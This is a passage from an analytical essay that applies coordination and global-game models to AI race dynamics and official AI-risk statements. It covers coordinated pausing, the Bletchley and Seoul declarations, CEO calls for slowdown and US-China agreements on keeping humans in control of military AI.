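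In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) is less hopeful about voluntary restraint. In the model, three labs each choose a constant share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A lab that speeds up improves its own chance of leading the market but counts only a third of the danger it adds. In the main scenario, the labs devote 50% to this research, pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut the share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 6%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the gap shrinks if the assumed risk is lower. If it is 25%, the common rule reduces the risk to about 4%.

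A voluntary pledge to follow the same rule would not hold in this model, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. If one lab restrained itself anyway, the other two would cut their share only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, and this reduction is little more than a quarter of what the common rule would achieve. The rivals might not even slow down. Gan finds that when one lab makes a small cut, the others follow only if the market prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would have without it, where N is the number of labs. Below that threshold, which is 3 times for three labs and 8 times for four, they speed up.

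None of these models gives the players private signals about how dangerous AI is. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and leave private information for later work. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states share the same uncertainty. Gan's labs know all the payoffs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the delay hides a rival's progress, but both firms still agree about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also mention a 2024 study by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in which players lack full information about each other's capabilities, which is different from being unsure about the danger. A search found no published work that directly applies a global game to AI policy.

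The race models therefore have the same gap as the older models of bank runs. They can show that restraint and racing are both possible, but not which will happen or how much a public warning would change the odds.

### Agreeing on the alarm in advance

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or developing biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models too. They all resume only when the models have met a safety threshold, as judged by the developers, an auditor or a regulator.

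Such a scheme could supply the alarm that Yudkowsky thought AI would lack. A failed test only has to be an event that everyone sees and has agreed in advance to act on, even if it doesn't prove that disaster is near. After the 1997 chess match, people could decide that chess had been a poor test because they had never agreed on what to do if a computer won. Developers who have agreed on a trigger also don't need to guess how their rivals have read the evidence, so private doubts about the danger matter less once a test has failed.

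In a prisoner's dilemma, the scheme needs penalties as well as a trigger. With the trigger alone, each developer would learn when its rivals were about to pause, which is when racing is most advantageous. In RAND's game with c = 1, a fine between 1 and 2 for accelerating turns the dilemma into a coordination game, and a fine above 2 makes caution the best choice whatever the rival does.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who enforces it. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the other three, they sign a contract with penalties, authorise a single auditor to test everyone's models and announce any failure, or face a legal requirement. They think the law should eventually require pauses, but see the shared auditor as the most promising compromise between what is desirable and what is feasible. An auditor who notifies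 everyone is like the bank manager who reads his message to a full hall, if each developer knows the others have received the notice.

A developer bound by contract could still break the agreement and pay the fine if a model was profitable enough, and competitors who agree to stop work together may violate antitrust law. The threshold for failing is also unsettled. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AGI labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but developers would have to agree on what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous.

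Developers might also raise a false alarm for their own benefit. A leading company could trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and one that had fallen behind could do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers as safeguards. Without these safeguards, developers who heard an alarm would have to ask who stood to gain from it, and each would know that the others were asking the same thing.

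## What can an official statement about AI risk be expected to do?

A failed test that every developer had promised to act on would be an unusually clear alarm. But most of the warnings that governments, international bodies and developers have issued describe a danger and leave the audience to decide what to do. Global games give a rough idea of how much such a warning can change, provided the audience faces a coordination problem.

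### An illustration with officials

Suppose officials in many agencies are playing the investment game, each deciding whether to back a costly rule on AI. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has measured any of the numbers. The state θ is the strength of the case for backing the rule. An official who backs it gets θ minus the share of the other officials who don't, and an official who doesn't back it gets 0.

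Each official has a private signal of θ and sees a public estimate y, both with a typical error of 1 (σ = τ = 1). At first y is 0.5, and officials act if their private signals are above 0.5. A government then publishes a statement that raises y to 0.8. This is a large move, almost a third of the distance between the states where acting never pays and those where it always does. A real statement would probably also make the public estimate more precise, but the example keeps τ at 1.

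The two signals are equally precise, so an official's estimate of θ is their average, and an official with a private signal of 0.2 now estimates θ at 0.5. If the statement affected only officials' estimates of θ, the new cutoff would be a private signal of 0.2. But each official also expects the others to act more readily. The cutoff estimate k solves k = Φ(0.816(k − 0.8)), so it is about 0.36, which corresponds to a private signal of 2k − 0.8, or about −0.08.

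| How officials respond to the statement | Private signal needed to act | Share acting when θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 0.50 | 50% |
| They use it only as information | 0.20 | 62% |
| They also expect the others to use it as information | 0.05 | 67% |
| Equilibrium | −0.08 | 72% |

When half of the officials act, those who do only break even. When 72% act, each of them gains 0.22.

The third row describes officials who think about the others but forget that the others are thinking about them. Cornand and Heinemann's laboratory players seldom reasoned further than that, so 67% may be more realistic than 72%.

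### What makes a statement weigh more or less

The strategic part of the effect depends on how many others each official thinks have read the statement. Suppose that all of them read it, but each thinks that nobody else did. They then act on any private signal above 0.2, and 62% act. If each thinks that half of the others read it and the rest still go by the old estimate, the cutoff is about 0.10 and 65% act. Believing that half of the others read it therefore produces only about a third of the strategic shift in the cutoff. The remaining two thirds comes from believing that the other half read it too, because each official can then rely on everyone having read it.

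Naming an action can matter even more than the evidence. Suppose the officials could back either of two rules, such as compulsory testing or a limit on computing power, and that the backers of one rule do nothing for the other. If nobody knows which rule the rest prefer, an official who acts expects only half of the others who act to join her, so she gets θ − 1 + l/2. When θ is 0.5, the shares who act on either rule are:

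| | Public estimate stays at 0.5 | Statement raises it to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement names neither rule | 28% | 43% |
| Statement names one rule, and all expect the others to choose it | 50% | 72% |

If officials care more about choosing the same rule than about which rule it is, a statement that names a rule will move more of them than a warning that names none, even if the statement gives no new information about the danger. If half of them strongly prefer the other rule, naming one will not get them all to choose the same rule.

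Precision also matters more here than it would for a lone reader. The next table again has a single rule and a statement that raises y from 0.5 to 0.8, but the public estimate has different typical errors:

| Typical error of the public estimate, τ | Share acting, information alone | Share acting, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 54% |
| 1 | 62% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 73% | 96% |

A well-supported warning can move almost everyone, but a vague or poorly supported one has little effect. If the error of the public estimate is below about 0.6, the game can again have several equilibria when that estimate is close to ½.

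Officials will also discount a speaker who gains from being believed. If they take the statement at half its face value, y rises only to 0.65 and about 62% act. A fully public warning from a half-trusted speaker then has about the same effect as a trusted warning that each official thinks only she has read.

Finally, the same statement has less effect when the audience is far from its threshold. With the original statement, the share acting rises from 7% to 18% if θ is −1, and from 93% to 98% if θ is 2. A warning may therefore seem to have failed because people's private information was still too reassuring, or seem to have succeeded because people were about to act anyway.

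### Reassurance, refusal, false alarm and vagueness

Reassurance works the same way in reverse. If a statement lowers y from 0.5 to 0.2, the share acting at θ = 0.5 falls to 28%, whereas the information alone would lower it to 38%. The harm is greatest when the reassurance is wrong. At θ = 1.2, acting is the better choice whatever the others do, but a reassurance of this size would cut the share acting from 76% to 55%.

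A false alarm does equal damage in the other direction. At θ = −0.2, acting is a loss even if everyone acts, and a mistaken warning raises the share who act from 24% to 45%. A false alarm can also weaken later warnings. If officials conclude that the speaker's typical error is 2 rather than 1, the next statement of the same strength leads 54% of them to act at θ = 0.5, instead of 72%. False alarms are hard to identify, however, because officials who act on a warning and see no disaster may never learn whether they prevented one or there was none to prevent.

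A speaker can also discourage action without mentioning the danger, by announcing that she will not take part. Suppose everyone knows that a fifth of the officials will never back the rule. After the original warning, about 48% of all officials act. If the other four-fifths had kept their old cutoff, about 58% would have acted. The ten-point difference comes from officials who would have acted but now think too few others will.

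Vague wording weakens a statement because it gives readers less information about θ and leaves each of them unsure how the others have read it. If an official takes a phrase like "significant risks" as a serious warning but thinks only half of her colleagues will, she is in the same position as if she thought only half of them had seen the statement. The one advantage of vague wording is that more governments will sign.

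### One sentence from scientists, and a declaration from governments

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This unofficial statement is a useful comparison because it contained almost no evidence. Readers mainly learned who was willing to endorse this view publicly. An official who wondered whether experts would back her if she raised the subject could now point to a list of names, and so could her colleagues.

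The signatories did not ask for a specific action. Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had asked developers to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer announced such a pause. A clear request is evidently not enough when its recipients would lose by complying.

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at a meeting hosted by Britain. The declaration was highly public, and its signatories included both the United States and China. It describes the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. After that, no signatory could easily suppose that the others dismissed the danger altogether.

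The commitments were much weaker. The governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of the most advanced AI, and they used "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times in a short text. They also allowed policies to differ with "national circumstances". A minister who read the declaration would learn that other governments were worried, but not what any of them would do or how bad things would have to get before they acted.

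The only thing they were definite about was that they expected to meet again in 2024, which they did in South Korea that May. According to the Australian government's page on *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate ministers' statement. This fits the idea that people can coordinate on a named step, though a follow-up meeting requires very little of governments.

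Governments did not adopt more demanding rules on the same scale. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, find that most existing efforts go no further than transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few try to limit the most advanced capabilities. Britain did set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 with £100 million over two years, but a government can do that without waiting for others to act.

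### A report without a recommendation

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley meeting. A large group of experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the scientific evidence and leaves the choice of policy to governments. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

By the tests above, the report should do well on precision, since the experts are summarising research, and on the speaker's interest, since most of them have no product to protect. It should do less well on publicity. Officials know the report exists, but they can't assume their counterparts have read a long technical document or drawn the same conclusion from it. The report also gives them no action to coordinate on. It is therefore most likely to affect what officials believe about the danger, and perhaps the terms in which they discuss it.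 Wilkinson and colleagues, for example, base their list of possible crises on the 2025 edition's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Governments can share a vocabulary and still assess the risk differently. In the same paper, published a month after the second edition, they write that "allies and rivals disagree over basic facts". They did not study the report's influence, and governments might disagree even more without it. But two editions have evidently not produced the shared view of the danger that an agreement would need.

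"We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement on AI's effects on the economy, appeared in July 2026, signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, objects that it calls for immediate action "without assigning a specific obligation to anyone". In terms of the example with two rules, the signatories raised y but left everyone to guess which rule the others would back. In the same weeks, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published proposals that named institutions, from compulsory third-party testing to an international forum led by Washington. These plans were the most specific, but an audience also had the most reason to question the motives behind them, since the companies were, as Görgen complains, designing their own regulators.

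### Nine hours in September

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down, warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed the call that day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

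This looks like what happens when a well-informed large player moves first and the others can see it. Each company may have been willing to speak once it knew it would not be alone. But the companies may have spoken in quick succession for other reasons. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning a few days earlier, so all four were responding to the same event and public attention. They may also have talked beforehand.

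The statements are weaker evidence of what the companies will do, because a developer gains when its rivals slow down, whether or not it slows down too. AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that the warnings quickly led people to ask what the companies had to gain. Steps that require a company to give something up are harder to dismiss. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Delaying a potentially record-breaking share offering is more convincing than a statement, although a company can have several reasons for it.

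Amodei's warning was unusually specific because it gave a date, which makes it easier for the audience to judge him later and riskier for him. If nothing of the kind has happened by the spring of 2027, some people will call it a false alarm, even though "as soon as" six months did not mean that it would happen by then.

Huamani and Chan also report that the companies' proposals depend on mutual action and, to an extent, on government regulation. Each company, like everyone else, has now heard the others say they want to slow down. If doubt about one another's views had been the main obstacle, these statements should have removed much of it. The obstacles Huamani and Chan list are competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump. These mostly concern what the companies would lose by slowing down, and only partly what they think of one another.

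### Two accounts of one meeting

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Chinese foreign ministry gave a more general account. It said that Xi called on the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the military agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

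The difference between the two accounts may not matter much to the two leaders, who know what they told each other, but it matters to everyone who has to act on the agreement. An American general who heard Bessent can't assume that her Chinese counterpart heard the same from his own government, and he can't assume that she expects him to have heard it. If both governments published the same text, both generals could make these assumptions.

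In November 2024, after Xi met President Biden in Peru, the White House said both leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the use of nuclear weapons, as quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). China had previously resisted making such a declaration publicly, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Its reluctance suggests that Chinese officials thought a public commitment would bind them in a way that a private understanding would not. In September 2026, the two countries agreed on something more concrete, a channel for handling incidents that involve AI, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, they agreed at the same summit to call the technology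 "super intelligence". Of these agreements, the channel gives officials the clearest thing to do, because each side can check whether the other answers.

Bessent also offered the reassurance that competition over AI would not affect the military agreement, because the agreement had nothing to do with competition. If he is right, each country would keep humans in control whatever the other did, and the agreement adds little. It would add most if each side wants to keep humans in control but fears that the other will gain speed by removing them. In that case competition is the entire problem, and the audience will look at the two governments' actions. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

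In Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches. From a refusal like this, other governments all learn at once that the country with many of the largest AI companies will not join a global scheme, though they learn nothing new about the danger. Others who were willing to join may then hold back, as in the example with the officials who never act. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could publish a common account of the military agreement.

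### What nobody has measured

None of these cases shows whether a statement changed what people thought others believed. Pollsters usually ask people for their own views of AI, not to guess what other people think. There seems to be no published survey or experiment on how AI risk statements affect these guesses, so the strategic part of the effect remains a conjecture carried over from economics.

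In principle, researchers could test this by giving the same statement to two groups of officials and telling only one group that everyone in it had received the statement. They would then ask each official how serious the danger is, how serious the average member of the group thinks it is, and whether she would support a particular rule. If publicity works as the theory predicts, the groups should give similar answers to the first question and different answers to the other two.

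The main practical problem is recruiting enough officials. If 62% of one group and 72% of the other backed the rule, as in the worked example, a study would need about 350 officials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the second figure were 67%, it would need about 1,400 in each group. Few governments have that many people working on AI policy, so a first study would probably have to use members of the public or researchers, and the results might not apply to ministers.

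### Were interests the obstacle all along?

Wilkinson and colleagues explain more simply why so little followed from these statements. They argue that international governance of AI has failed because the main players want different things, and that this "cannot be resolved with better-designed summits or clearer sets of principles". The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, sees no reason to restrain them by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. Countries with smaller AI industries want access to the technology and investment more than they want strict rules, and companies have commercial reasons to resist costly ones.

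To represent this objection in the worked example, suppose that officials who stay out benefit from the others' action as much as those who join, so that staying out yields l instead of 0. The gain from acting is then θ − 1, whatever the others do. With y at 0.5 and θ at 0.5, only 16% act. The statement raises this to 24%, entirely through the information it gives each official, so it makes no difference who else has read it. If the others' action benefits those who stay out more than those who join, publicity discourages action, because an official who expects the others to respond to the warning has more reason to leave the work to them.

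Much of the record fits this account. Governments readily agreed to describe the danger, meet again and open a channel for incidents, none of which required them to give up much. When they went further, they took steps they could take alone. According to Görgen, for instance, an American executive order of June 2026 scheduled a process for reviewing advanced models before their release. The same government rejects global rules, and it is hard to explain this by saying that it doubts the danger or is waiting to learn what others think.

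But Wilkinson and colleagues also write that agreements "cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk", which is a point about beliefs as well as interests. If governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, a statement that brings their estimates closer together could change what they see as their interest, just as a higher estimate of the danger turns the prisoner's dilemma in RAND's model into a coordination game. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, gives beliefs about the other side a larger role. She argues that the United States and China each need to see what the other fears about AI and how it is responding, so that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for reckless speed. This could help even if neither trusted the other.

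Interests therefore seem to explain the behavior of the two leading governments and the developers better than beliefs about others do, at least for measures that would make them lose a lead. Beliefs about others may matter more for legislators, smaller countries and researchers, who gain less by staying out while others act. A statement aimed at this second group could still change what the first group does by making a law or a treaty more likely, but this would be slower than the route that people who write such statements usually have in mind.

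Wilkinson and colleagues expect real progress only after a crisis, as when the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international agreement on nuclear safety. They note that experts had long understood the risks in such cases. A crisis raises everyone's estimate of the danger and does so publicly, so we can't tell from past crises whether the higher estimates or the publicity matters more. Crises also tend to leave little time to agree on a response, so Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to draft treaties now, settle which uses of AI are unacceptable, and define in advance the conditions that would trigger emergency powers.

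Such preparation can help even if nobody becomes more worried, as in the example with two rules. But it helps only among officials who would act if enough others did. If a government or company would gain by staying out, the prepared text also needs penalties, as coordinated pausing does.
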